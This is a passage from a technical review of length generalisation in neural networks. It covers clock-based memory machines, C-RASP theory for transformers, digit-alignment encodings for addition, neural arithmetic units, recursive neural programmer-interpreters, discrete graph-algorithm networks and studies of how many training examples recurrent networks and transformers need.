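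$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}.$$

For $L = 60$ and $n = 120$, the formula gives 75%. Measured accuracies differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average, although it has no parameters fitted to the data.

In another experiment, He and Wu gave the controller the number of the current step, which the theory warns against. All nine runs on reversal, duplication and stack manipulation still scored 100% at length 500, but accuracy on modular arithmetic fell to between 29% and 67%. The difference was also visible on short inputs. Shifting the step number on strings of 31 to 40 symbols changed at most 0.05% of the answers in the nine successful runs, but 33% to 55% in the modular arithmetic runs. Access to a coordinate such as the step number therefore does not force a network to fail. Training sometimes leaves the coordinate unused, and nobody has explained when this happens.

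Approximate matching did more consistent damage. If a lookup averages over records with nearly matching readings, the result depends on the distance between the readings, which is a coordinate. All fifteen runs with this change fit the training lengths, but on the four tasks that require remembering earlier symbols, they scored 48% to 71% at length 500. Ordinary attention is also a weighted average, which may be part of the transformer's problem.

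### Where the machine failed

No run of the machine fit bracketed arithmetic, equation solving, multiplication, square roots or sorting. Sorting five kinds of symbol seems to require four separate counts, but the machine had only three clocks. With a fourth clock, one run out of three sorted perfectly at every length tested. The failure on bracketed arithmetic is more worrying, because He and Wu had handwritten a procedure for it that needs only one clock, and training did not produce it. Two of the three trained machines did almost as well on short inputs when the memory returned nothing, apparently because they had stored the short inputs in the controller.

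Three runs fit the training data but did not extrapolate. Two of them kept a low error rate at all lengths and just missed the 99% accuracy mark. In the third, which tracked a position on a cycle of five, accuracy fell from 95.6% at lengths just above 40 to 50.1% near 500.

The most instructive failure was in binary addition. Machines trained on inputs of up to ten symbols, more than the $N^*$ of 9, gave the right sums within that range. He and Wu then tested them on pairs of random 100-bit numbers. The machines got only 4% to 11% of the four lowest bits wrong, but 37% to 49% of the bits beyond the twentieth, and they got no complete sum right. They were using the memory, since removing it ruined their answers on short sums too, but they had learned a procedure that agrees with addition only on small numbers. Machines trained on up to twenty symbols got at least 99.2% of the 100-bit sums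 entirely right. Restricting the memory made generalisation possible here, but whether it happened still depended on the range of the training examples.

### Which rules does a transformer extend?

Transformers have no clocks, but a parallel theory applies to them. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers are likely to generalise in length on tasks that can be solved by short programs in RASP-L, a restricted language. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the conjecture precise using a related language, C-RASP, in which programs work mainly by counting. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions that satisfy some condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare them. A majority vote takes one comparison, between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. To check whether a string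 contains "ab", a program counts the b's that come directly after an a and tests whether there is at least one.

The framework allows only limited use of position. The positional vectors must repeat with some fixed period, so a program may distinguish odd places from even ones, for example. Any further effect of position on attention must come from a function $\phi(i,j)$ of two places $i \le j$ that is *translation-invariant* and *local*:

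$$\phi(i,j) = \phi(i+s,\, j+s) \ \text{ for every shift } s \ge 0, \qquad \phi(i,j) = 0 \ \text{ if } j - i > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is some fixed distance. "The symbol directly before this one" satisfies both conditions. "The symbol at place 7" violates the first, and "the symbol half the string back" has no fixed $\tau$. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends the same requirements to differences between symbols, for tasks where the vocabulary grows as well.

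In He and Wu's terms, translation invariance removes dependence on absolute position, and locality removes the dependence on long distances that could otherwise replace it. This helps explain why rotary positional encodings, which make attention depend on relative distance, did not solve the problem for the transformers in the table above. Training on 40 symbols includes neither a sixtieth position nor a relative distance of 60.

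Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealised form of training. For each $n$, the procedure picks a transformer that matches the target function on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and has nearly the lowest possible complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on the part of attention between distant places that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program with periodic and local positions computes the target, then from some $n$ onwards the chosen transformer is correct up to length $n$, twice the maximum length of its examples. The proof resembles the second part of He and Wu's theorem. The conditions and the score leave finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some finite length, so only correct ones remain once $n$ is large enough.

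The two theories are in some tension over counts, because a count is a coordinate by He and Wu's definition, yet C-RASP programs rely on counts. They are compatible because they make different assumptions about the learner. He and Wu's first result applies to learners that could just as well adopt the wrong twin. Huang and colleagues assume a preference for low complexity, which excludes the twin because a program that compares two counts but makes an exception at 5,017 is more complex than one without the exception. Their guarantee therefore needs a bias in training as well as one in the architecture. They argue that standard starting weights already tend to keep the distance penalty small, but ordinary training does not minimise their score.

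Majority voting, checking balanced brackets and copying a string without repeated symbols all satisfy the conditions. Parity, copying arbitrary strings and adding $n$-digit numbers do not. For the last two, Huang and colleagues used an argument about communication. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input of length $2N$ and Bob has the second. If a transformer meets the conditions, attention can sort Alice's symbols into a fixed number of groups, and Bob needs only a summary of each group, about $C \log N$ bits in total for some constant $C$. But if the second half is supposed to be a copy of the first, Bob needs every symbol, which takes more than $C \log N$ bits for long enough strings.

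They then tested these predictions by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols. The main test used inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. For seventeen formal languages from an earlier benchmark, they found C-RASP programs for thirteen and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised only on the thirteen. Results on eight algorithmic problems also matched the predictions, including success at copying strings without repeated symbols and failure when symbols repeated. LSTMs had done well on all seventeen languages in earlier work, so the split between the thirteen and the four reflects a limit of transformers rather than of the tasks.

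The agreement is impressive for a theory about idealised training. However, it covers only lengths up to three times the training maximum, and the authors chose training settings partly by accuracy on lengths between 50 and 100. C-RASP also predicts better than the usual measures of what transformers can express. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that a transformer could in principle solve every task in Zhou and colleagues' study, yet success on longer inputs varied in line with C-RASP's predictions.

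One set of results seemed to contradict the theory. If no string contains more than $k$ 1s, a C-RASP program can compute parity by checking whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to $k$. Yet transformers fail to generalise on this task even when $k$ is 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* explains this by the length of the program. The list of cases grows in proportion to $k$, whereas a program that checks for more than $k$ 1s only has to include the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits. For the restricted versions of C-RASP studied there, the number of examples that suffices is exponential in program length. It is therefore exponential in $k$ for bounded parity but only polynomial in $k$ for the threshold task, on which trained transformers generalised almost perfectly. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because these are upper bounds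 and nobody has proved that bounded parity requires so many examples. For C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length.

### How to line up the digits

Addition falls outside C-RASP only when written in its usual format. In 478+356=834, the digits to be added together are four positions apart, and in sums of 100-digit numbers they are 101 positions apart. Most remedies let the network find these digits without relying on this distance.

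The simplest remedy changes only the data format. Numbers are written with the units digit first, so each output digit depends only on columns the network has already processed. The network no longer has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit, but the columns are still not lined up. He and Wu's binary addition task uses this order, and none of their transformers fit even the training lengths. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites earlier work with a similar limit for multiplication. That work combined reversed output with deeper networks, easy-to-hard training and balanced data, and raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%, but only at that length.

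*Index hints* label each digit, using the same label for digits in the same place, so that the sum might be written a4 b7 c8 + a3 b5 c6. The network can then find the partner of 7 by looking for the other b, regardless of how far away it is. This also changes only the data. But if longer sums need letters that never occurred in training, the labels can cause the same problem as unfamiliar positions, so training has to cover every label.

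Two other methods put the labels in the positional encoding. *Abacus embeddings*, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, number the digits within each operand instead of across the whole string. *Position coupling*, from Cho and colleagues the same year, gives the same position number to digits of equal place value in both operands and the answer. In 2025 Cho and colleagues combined coupling with written intermediate steps to handle more operands as well as longer ones. Barman and colleagues' column signals work on the same principle.

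Both methods change how the network receives its input and leave the attention layers to learn the rest. According to Papazov and colleagues, the best formats and encodings extend to two to seven times the training length, which is a gain over ordinary transformers but far short of a rule that holds at every length. Another approach draws position numbers at random from a wide range during training, so that the network has already seen every number it will need. Ruoss and colleagues tried this alongside other encodings. In their results, as quoted by He and Wu, the best transformer for each task reached 95.1% on reversal, 75.1% on duplication and 64.5% on binary addition, so familiar position numbers evidently help more with some tasks than with others.

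*Attention Bias as an Inductive Bias* reports stronger results from changing attention. Its standard is near-perfect accuracy on inputs at least ten times as long as those in training. The first method, attention bias scaffolding, masks attention so that each position can use only the positions the designer allows. A transformer with these masks generalised completely on tasks including addition and parity. The second method, attention bias calibration, adds a training stage in which the model learns the right biases. It also achieved complete generalisation, but only on tasks the model could already do within the training range. The success on parity does not contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, which does not cover transformers with task-specific masks.

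These remedies differ in how much of the algorithm the designer has worked out beforehand:

| Remedy | What it changes | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits | data format | the order in which to process columns |
| Index hints | data format | which digits share a column |
| Abacus embeddings | positional encoding | each digit's place within its number |
| Position coupling | positional encoding | which digits of the operands and answer share a column |
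| Attention bias scaffolding | attention | where to look at each step |
| Attention bias calibration | attention and training | an extra stage that finds where to look |

In all of them, the network still has to learn the 200-entry table and the carry. But column addition works largely because the columns are lined up, and a label for decimal places doesn't help with parity. Calibration comes closest to a general bias because the designer doesn't need to know the algorithm.

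Lining up the columns may also leave other errors uncorrected. Shintani tried simplified versions of several of these encodings on the small transformer from the start of this section. Two of them raised the share of correctly predicted characters in the wider layout from 20% to 33% and 36%, but the share of fully correct answers stayed at zero. These were loose imitations in a tiny model, so the results are weak evidence about the original methods. Training on both layouts did help, raising accuracy on the wider one to 44.3%. Even then, the model got no genuine three-digit sums right in the simplest test, where no carry enters the hundreds column.

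Shintani traced part of the remaining failure to the hundreds digit. In a sum of two two-digit numbers, this digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The training data therefore fit two rules, "add the hundreds" and "write down the carry", and the model had apparently learned the second. Adding examples aimed at this error reduced it, but adding the same number of ordinary examples did not. After further targeted training, a somewhat larger model reached 82.2% on the hardest three-digit sums. Layout was not the only problem, and each later repair came from data chosen by someone who had diagnosed the mistake.

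### Multiplication on a grid

Wei argues that the long distances in such tasks come from the layout and the architecture together, not from the task. To multiply two $n$-bit binary numbers, for example, he arranges the products of all pairs of bits, $a_i \cdot b_j$, in a grid with $2n$ rows and $n$ columns. At each step, values outside the first column slide one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. Each cell thus depends only on its immediate neighbours.

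For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four 1s. After one step, the first column contains 1, 2, 1, 0 from top to bottom. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the row below, which gives 1, 0, 2, 0. The same happens to the new 2, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. This is 9 in binary, with the lowest bit first.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights to carry out one such step, using the same weights at every cell and rounding the results to whole numbers. Each training example paired a grid from a random point in the multiplication of 2- to 6-bit numbers with the correct next grid. Applied repeatedly, the network got every test product right up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the training length, although the tests used only 50 pairs at each of the larger sizes. All ten random seeds succeeded. Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, learned the single step perfectly from the same grids,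 but when they had to repeat it, their accuracy fell to zero beyond the training range. The grid layout was therefore not enough on its own, and the architecture also had to be restricted to using nearby cells.

Wei's grid also already contains every partial product, and the targets spell out each step of long multiplication, so the network had to learn only how to slide values and resolve carries. This comes close to the overly specific bias that Fujisawa and Kanai warned about. By contrast, He and Wu's machine received only the factors and the answers, and it never fit multiplication, even on short inputs. Their theory predicts this failure, since no machine of their kind can multiply bit by bit as the factors arrive. When they wrote the schoolbook procedure into the controller by hand and allowed about $n^2/2$ additional steps without new input, the machine multiplied correctly at lengths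 up to 100.

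## Do networks need a small set of reusable operations?

Wei's multiplier learned one local step and then repeated it. Fujisawa and Kanai's proposal generalises the idea: a network should find a small set of operations and reuse them. Suppose a procedure is always in one of finitely many states, reads one of finitely many symbols at each step, and looks up in a table $T$ what to write and which state comes next:

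$$(s_{t+1},\, y_t) = T(s_t,\, x_t).$$

A learner whose table agrees with $T$ on every entry will be right on every input, provided it starts in the right state, reads the right symbols in the right order, uses the same table at every step and stops when the procedure stops. This follows by induction, because the state is right at the start and a right state at one step gives a right state at the next. For addition, the table has 200 entries, and a few hundred short sums can cover them all.

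The conditions after "provided" matter as much as the table. Networks often have the right operations but still fail because something else enters the state or because they stop too early.

### Units with arithmetic built in

The most direct approach is to build arithmetic into the network as a component. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) began with the task of outputting the input number unchanged, which needs no arithmetic. They trained small feedforward networks on numbers between −5 and 5 and tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. With every nonlinear activation function they tried, the error grew outside the training range, and it grew most with the sharply curved functions.

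Their remedy starts from a layer without an activation function, $a = Wx$, whose weights should all be −1, 0 or 1, so that each output subtracts, ignores or adds each input. Gradient descent cannot adjust a weight that has only three possible values, so they computed each weight from two unrestricted ones. The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) adds a path that works on logarithms, where adding amounts to multiplying, and a gate $g$ that mixes the two paths:

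$$W = \tanh(\hat W)\odot\sigma(\hat M), \qquad m = \exp\big(W\ln(|x|+\epsilon)\big),$$
$$g = \sigma(Gx), \qquad y = g\odot a + (1-g)\odot m.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. With inputs 6 and 3 and weights 1 and −1, the first path gives 6 − 3 = 3 and the second gives exp(ln 6 − ln 3) = 2, so the result is subtraction when the gate is 1 and division when it is 0.

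Such a unit has addition built in, so training only finds which inputs to combine and how. Its inputs are also magnitudes rather than strings of digits, so it doesn't need to carry. Training often fails even with this help.

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, measured how often. Each input was a list of 100 numbers between 1 and 2. The target was the sum, difference or product of two subtotals, each taken over a different stretch of the list. The test numbers lay between 2 and 6, and a run succeeded only if its test error was below that of a solution whose weights were off by 0.00001. They also designed two simpler units, the neural addition unit (NAU) and the neural multiplication unit (NMU):

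$$\text{NAU: } y = \sum_i w_i x_i,\ \ -1 \le w_i \le 1; \qquad \text{NMU: } y = \prod_i (w_i x_i + 1 - w_i),\ \ 0 \le w_i \le 1.$$

In the NMU, a weight of 0 turns its factor into 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Inputs of 3, 5 and 7 with weights 1, 0 and 1 give 3 × 1 × 7 = 21. If the middle weight gets stuck at 0.1, the result is 3 × 1.4 × 7 = 29.4, so an almost correct weight is not good enough. A penalty that grows during training therefore pushes every weight towards a whole number. The success rates over 100 random seeds were:

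| Operation | NALU | Plain linear layers | New units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% | 100% | 100% (NAU) |
| Subtraction | 14% | 7% | 100% (NAU) |
| Multiplication | 0% | – | 98% (NMU) |

Much of the NALU's trouble comes from its gate. Madsen and Johansen observed that the addition and multiplication paths both settle early in training, and that the gate then closes one of them almost at random. The closed path no longer receives a useful gradient, so training can't reverse a wrong choice. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) describes another flaw. The gate depends on the inputs, and $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, so a gate that selects addition for the inputs 2 and 2 must select multiplication for −2 and −2.

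Division causes a different problem. The logarithmic path computes $\prod_i (|x_i|+\epsilon)^{w_i}$, so if $\epsilon$ is 0.0000001, an input of 0 with a weight of −1 produces ten million. Even slightly negative weights can make the output very large when inputs are near zero. There is also no good way to choose the starting weights, because stable training usually relies on an average output of zero, which this path cannot have. The NMU avoids both problems by dropping logarithms, and with them division. Madsen and Johansen also removed the gate and chose the operation themselves by deciding which unit to put in each layer.

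*Neural Power Units* (2020) reintroduced division with a new unit. Mistry and colleagues then compared all the arithmetic units on the simplest problem, which has two inputs, both relevant. They tested nine ranges of training numbers with 25 seeds. The NAU learned addition and subtraction on every range. No unit learned multiplication or division on every range, and the NALU never learned division. When Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs, even the NAU failed to learn addition from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2, probably because it is hard to tell which of such similar numbers went into the sum.

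A unit can also reach right answers with the wrong operation. Madsen and Johansen attached their multiplication unit to an image recogniser and trained the two together on products of handwritten digits. The recogniser could output 81 for a 9, and the unit could turn it back into 9 with a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They needed another penalty to rule this out.

### Networks that call programs

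In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) gave their neural programmer-interpreter (NPI) a scratch pad but left it to learn the addition table. The scratch pad has four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, with one pointer in each row. An LSTM receives the four symbols under the pointers and a vector that identifies the current program. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished. A stack stores the state of the calling program until the called one returns.

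To compute 96 + 125, the program ADD calls ADD1, which reads 6 and 5, writes 1, and calls CARRY to put a 1 in the next column. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers left. On the next call, ADD1 reads 9, 2 and the carried 1, writes 2, and carries again. One more round gives the answer, 221.

The training data consist of *execution traces*, which give the correct call, arguments and stopping decision at every step. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the NPI was right at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Reed and de Freitas compared it with ordinary sequence-to-sequence LSTMs without programs or traces. Given each sum as a plain string, the LSTM reliably predicted only one or two digits. With the operands reversed and stacked in columns, it barely got beyond five digits. When it could also output each answer digit as soon as it had read that column, it worked up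 to just over 2,000 digits. Changing the data format alone was therefore enough to produce most of the gain in length.

The library of programs did help in other ways. The NPI sorted lists of 20 numbers almost perfectly after 8 example traces, whereas the LSTM needed over 250 examples to sort well. Reed and de Freitas also froze the trained network and added a program for finding the largest number in a list. This program calls the existing sorting program and then moves the pointers to the end. Training adjusted only the vectors for two new programs. The network learned the task perfectly on short lists and did no worse on its earlier tasks.

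The NPI was less successful at sorting longer lists. It used bubble sort, which sweeps through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it began to fail on lists of about 60, where its sweeps took the wrong number of steps.

### Proving a program correct from finitely many cases

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, fixed this by having programs call themselves. In their version of addition, ADD handles one column, shifts the pointers and then calls itself. Every call starts with the LSTM's state reset to zero, so the number of columns already processed cannot influence it. Without recursion, a single call to ADD processes the whole sum, and the LSTM's state can keep a running count, which is a coordinate in He and Wu's sense.

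Cai and colleagues trained bubble sort on 100 traces of two-element lists, with recursion in none, one or all three of the places where the algorithm repeats itself. They tested 30 random lists of each length:

| List length | No recursion | Partial recursion | Full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three versions had the same operations for comparing, swapping and moving. They differed in how much of the past remained in the state when an operation was called again. A library of reusable operations is therefore not sufficient. The architecture was also the same in all three, since the original NPI could already run recursive programs and Cai and colleagues changed only the traces.

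Recursion also makes it possible to prove that a trained network is correct. Each call runs for a bounded number of steps and reads finitely many symbols, so one can list every sequence of readings that could occur within a call. Cai and colleagues built problems that together produce all these sequences and checked that the trained network's output matched the correct program's at every step. If it does, each call leaves the scratch pad as the correct program would, so the next call begins in a situation the check has already covered.

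Proving the recursive adder correct took 20,181 test problems, assuming numbers of equal length without leading zeros. This is far more than the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry because each call spans two neighbouring columns. The adder passed them all after training on 200 traces of at most three digits. For quicksort, a faster sorting method, a single list of ten numbers covered every case. The nonrecursive adder also made no errors on sums of up to 5,000 digits, but no comparable finite check could prove it correct. In a harder test, both adders were trained on only five one-digit sums. The recursive adder then solved long sums made up of those five, but the nonrecursive one did not.

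The proof assumes that the scratch pad, pointers and stack, which are ordinary software, work correctly. It also requires a small set of possible inputs for the network to read. To verify bubble sort, Cai and colleagues had to replace the two numbers under the pointers with a signal showing which was larger. If the digits were photographs, there might be infinitely many cases to check.

Traces are also hard to obtain, because someone must already have the algorithm. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) replaces them with a search over possible calls, but it requires a specification of each program and a test of whether the program has done its job, so someone still has to decide what the operations are. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a system that learns its own instructions, which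 one shared network executes in sequence. The sharing is meant to force the instructions to be reusable, but the failure of the 2022 recurrent model showed that sharing alone can hardly guarantee this.

### States that cannot drift

A recurrent network's state is a list of real numbers, and small errors in it can grow from step to step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, forced the state to take one of finitely many values after every step, which removes small errors before they build up. Their networks run algorithms on graphs, where each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour at each step. A network shared by all nodes then computes the node's next state from its current state and that message.

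Edge lengths aren't limited to a fixed set of values, so the network handles them separately. It uses them only to break ties between otherwise equal neighbours, and processes them with a few built-in operations, such as keeping a length or adding it to another.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on up to 1,600. Their network scored 100% on all six algorithms at every size. The table compares it with the stronger of two conventional networks on graphs of 1,600 nodes:

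| Algorithm | Conventional: nodes correct | Conventional: whole graphs correct | Discrete: whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |

Because there were finitely many states and only one message at a time, they could also check every possible transition and so confirm that the trained networks follow the algorithms on graphs of any size. Papazov and colleagues seek the same kind of guarantee, but they extract the discrete machine after training instead of imposing it throughout.

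Besides discrete states, these networks had *hints* during training, which are the correct intermediate states of the algorithm, and the experimenters set the number of steps to match the correct run. Networks with hints but no discrete states did no better than the conventional networks. Networks with discrete states but no hints also failed, even on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers of increasing distance from a starting node. The best of these with $k$ states mostly used the states to number the layers, which is the kind of coordinate that finite states were meant to prevent, and went wrong beyond distance $k$. Two states per node and two per edge are enough for the correct algorithm and leave little room for such numbering, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova recommend using as few states as possible. But none of their networks without hints reached a perfect score, even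 on the validation data.

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) found a similar dependence in sorting. A conventional network trained with hints often had the sorted list in its internal state well before insertion sort would have finished, so it was not following the algorithm. A discrete version trained on lists of 16 numbers ran perfectly on lists of 64 and 128, but only after the researchers directly supervised an extra node carrying a global signal.

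### Some tables are easier to learn than others

The induction argument applies equally to every finite table, but training results differ between tables. Dawes and colleagues showed this by changing the rule for carrying. Ordinary addition carries a 1, but swapping the names of the digits 1 and 2 in base 3 gives a rule that always carries a 2. Counting then runs 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11. Other rules carry different values for different pairs of digits. There are $b^{b-2}$ valid rules for two-digit numbers in base $b$, which is 3 in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5.

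Some of these rules stop being associative on longer numbers. Under one base-4 rule, (001 + 002) + 003 gives 322, but 001 + (002 + 003) gives 022. The rule still defines an answer for every pair of numbers, so a network can train on it.

Dawes and colleagues trained the same small GRU on three-digit sums under each rule. It learned the rules that always carry the same value and a fairly regular subset of the others. It did much worse on the remaining rules, and the gap widened on longer numbers, although every rule in base $b$ fits in a table of $b^2$ entries.

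Two properties predicted accuracy on six-digit sums especially well. One was how often three numbers have the same sum however they are grouped, which had a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. The other was how jagged the borders are in a table of carries. The table covers all pairs of $k$-digit numbers, and each cell is coloured by the value carried out of the last column. The ordinary rule gives a straight border between colours at every $k$, while irregular rules give a border that becomes more jagged as $k$ grows. Jaggedness, measured as a fractal dimension, had a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy. The rules fall into the same clusters on both measures, so the experiment cannot show which property matters.

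The encoding of the digits also had an effect. When each digit had an unrelated code, all the single-value carries were equivalent for the network. In base 5, when neighbouring digits had similar codes, the network learned to carry 1 or 4 faster than 2 or 3. Reordering the codes as 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 reversed the advantage.

All of these networks received aligned digits, units first. Such a format can help a lot. In Reed and de Freitas's comparison, it took a similar network from about two digits to 2,000. Dawes and colleagues use "curriculum" to mean this way of presenting the digits, rather than a progression from easy to hard examples. Reed and de Freitas did vary the mix of examples during training, drawing more from whichever programs had the highest error. This worked much better than their best hand-designed schedule.

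### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

*Modular Neural Computer* (Leon, 2026) shows what reusable operations can do without training. Leon calculated all the weights of a neural network with an external memory. At each step, a controller switches on one module and selects the memory cells to read and write. To find the smallest number in a list, one module copies the first number, another compares it with each later one, and a third stops. To pick the smaller of two numbers, the comparing module subtracts the gap between them from their sum and halves the result, so for 7 and 4 it gives (11 − 3)/2 = 4. The procedure is exact for any list that fits in memory. Leon also reports that a trained network with external memory learned the same task on short lists but did not extend reliably to much longer ones. The hand-built system is strong evidence about what such networks can express, but it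 doesn't show whether training would find a similar solution.

A network must reuse its weights for a rule to hold at every length, because it has finitely many weights and inputs can be arbitrarily long. It does not need a separate library of named operations, at least for addition. Neither the LSTM that reached 2,000 digits nor the GRU of Dawes and colleagues had one.

Reusable operations are helpful, especially when something like recursion also keeps irrelevant history out of the state. They reduce the number of examples needed and can make it possible to prove that a trained network is correct. But in every case where researchers proved a network correct, they had supplied the intermediate steps of an algorithm they already knew. Nobody in this line of work has yet trained a network on questions and answers alone, let it find its own operations, and then verified them exhaustively.

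## Can recurrence make a network work step by step?

A table of operations helps a network only if the network can apply it enough times. Adding two 100-digit numbers column by column takes 100 steps, but a 16-layer transformer puts every sum through the same 16 layers. Fujisawa and Kanai's second proposal was explicit stepwise processing, with more steps for harder inputs. Recurrence is the obvious way to do this, because a recurrent network can reuse its weights for as many steps as the input requires.

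### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits made of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) gives the standard definitions of two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹. In TC⁰, the depth is constant and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1) and can take any number of inputs. In NC¹, each gate takes a fixed number of inputs and there are no majority gates, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.

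A transformer that answers in a single pass computes only functions in TC⁰, provided its numbers have limited precision. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this by showing that constant-depth circuits can multiply two such numbers and can add up numbers from all positions, which is most of what attention does. A fixed number of layers therefore also needs only constant depth. Parity is also in TC⁰, so the depth limit does not explain why transformers fail to learn it.

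Composing permutations is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row, each instruction rearranges them, and the task is to work out their final order. The sequence of instructions matters even with three cups. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in reverse order gives CAB. Five cups have 120 arrangements, so a table of 14,400 entries (120 × 120) covers every update, and a machine that reads one instruction at a time needs only this table. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares the task to working out who "the child of the enemy of Ann" is.

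This problem is complete for NC¹, meaning that very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into it. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, the two classes would be equal. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) notes that most researchers think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) states that, unless they are equal, no transformer with fixed depth and only polynomial growth in width can solve the problem for inputs of every length.

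Despite the theorem, a transformer with a few dozen layers might have enough depth for any realistic input. Composition is associative, so the network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take only ten rounds. This does not show that training would find such a solution.

### How many examples does each network need?

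Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues studied what training finds in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, using more than 200,000 training runs. The main task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo $m$, keeping only the remainder after division by $m$. With $m = 2$, this is parity. They used nine moduli from 2 to 100 and sequences of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and modulus 5, the three forms of supervision were:

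| Supervision | What the network learns to output |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0, after the whole sequence |
| Chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, after the whole sequence |
| Aligned chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, each as soon as its number arrives |

For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on held-out sequences. The test sequences came from the same range of lengths as the training data, so these results show how much data is needed to learn the task at those lengths. The table shows the smallest training-set sizes for parity with outcome supervision and evenly mixed lengths. The dense state-space model is a recurrent network with a linear update.

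| Maximum length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, six layers | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, one layer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space model, one layer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

Only 2,044 binary strings have between two and ten bits, so the transformer had to train on more than a quarter of them to learn the rest. With larger moduli and outcome supervision, it learned only sums of up to five numbers modulo 3 or 5. It failed to learn sums of that length modulo 10, even though the search allowed training sets containing nearly all of the 111,100 possible sequences. The dense state-space model learned sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 10 from about 4,500 examples.

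Intermediate steps helped the transformer greatly when it generated them after the input. For sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, it needed 1,700 examples this way, compared with two million in the aligned format. Recurrent networks did best with the aligned format, which matches the order in which their state changes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked whether a network uses one solution for all lengths. Let $N^*_n$ be the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N^*_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. The *sharing factor* is

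$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N^*_n}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}.$$

$\kappa$ is greater than 1 if examples of one length help with another, and about 1 if each length requires its own solution. For addition modulo 5, $\kappa$ was well above 1 for both recurrent networks with outcome or aligned supervision. For the transformer, it was about 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it was only 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate transformers for each length combined. The pattern was the same for composing permutations of five objects.

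This evidence for separate solutions is indirect, since it comes from counting examples and not from inspecting the weights, but it fits the results on longer inputs. At twice the training length, the transformers were at chance in practically every setting, whereas the recurrent networks with aligned supervision were almost always perfect for moduli up to 20. With outcome supervision, the LSTM was less reliable. It computed parity perfectly on longer inputs after training on up to 5, 10 or 20 bits, but not after training on up to 30.

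The paper's explanation is the *induction bias*, a pun on the induction step in a mathematical proof. A recurrent network has access to the past only through its current state $h_t$, so

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t).$$

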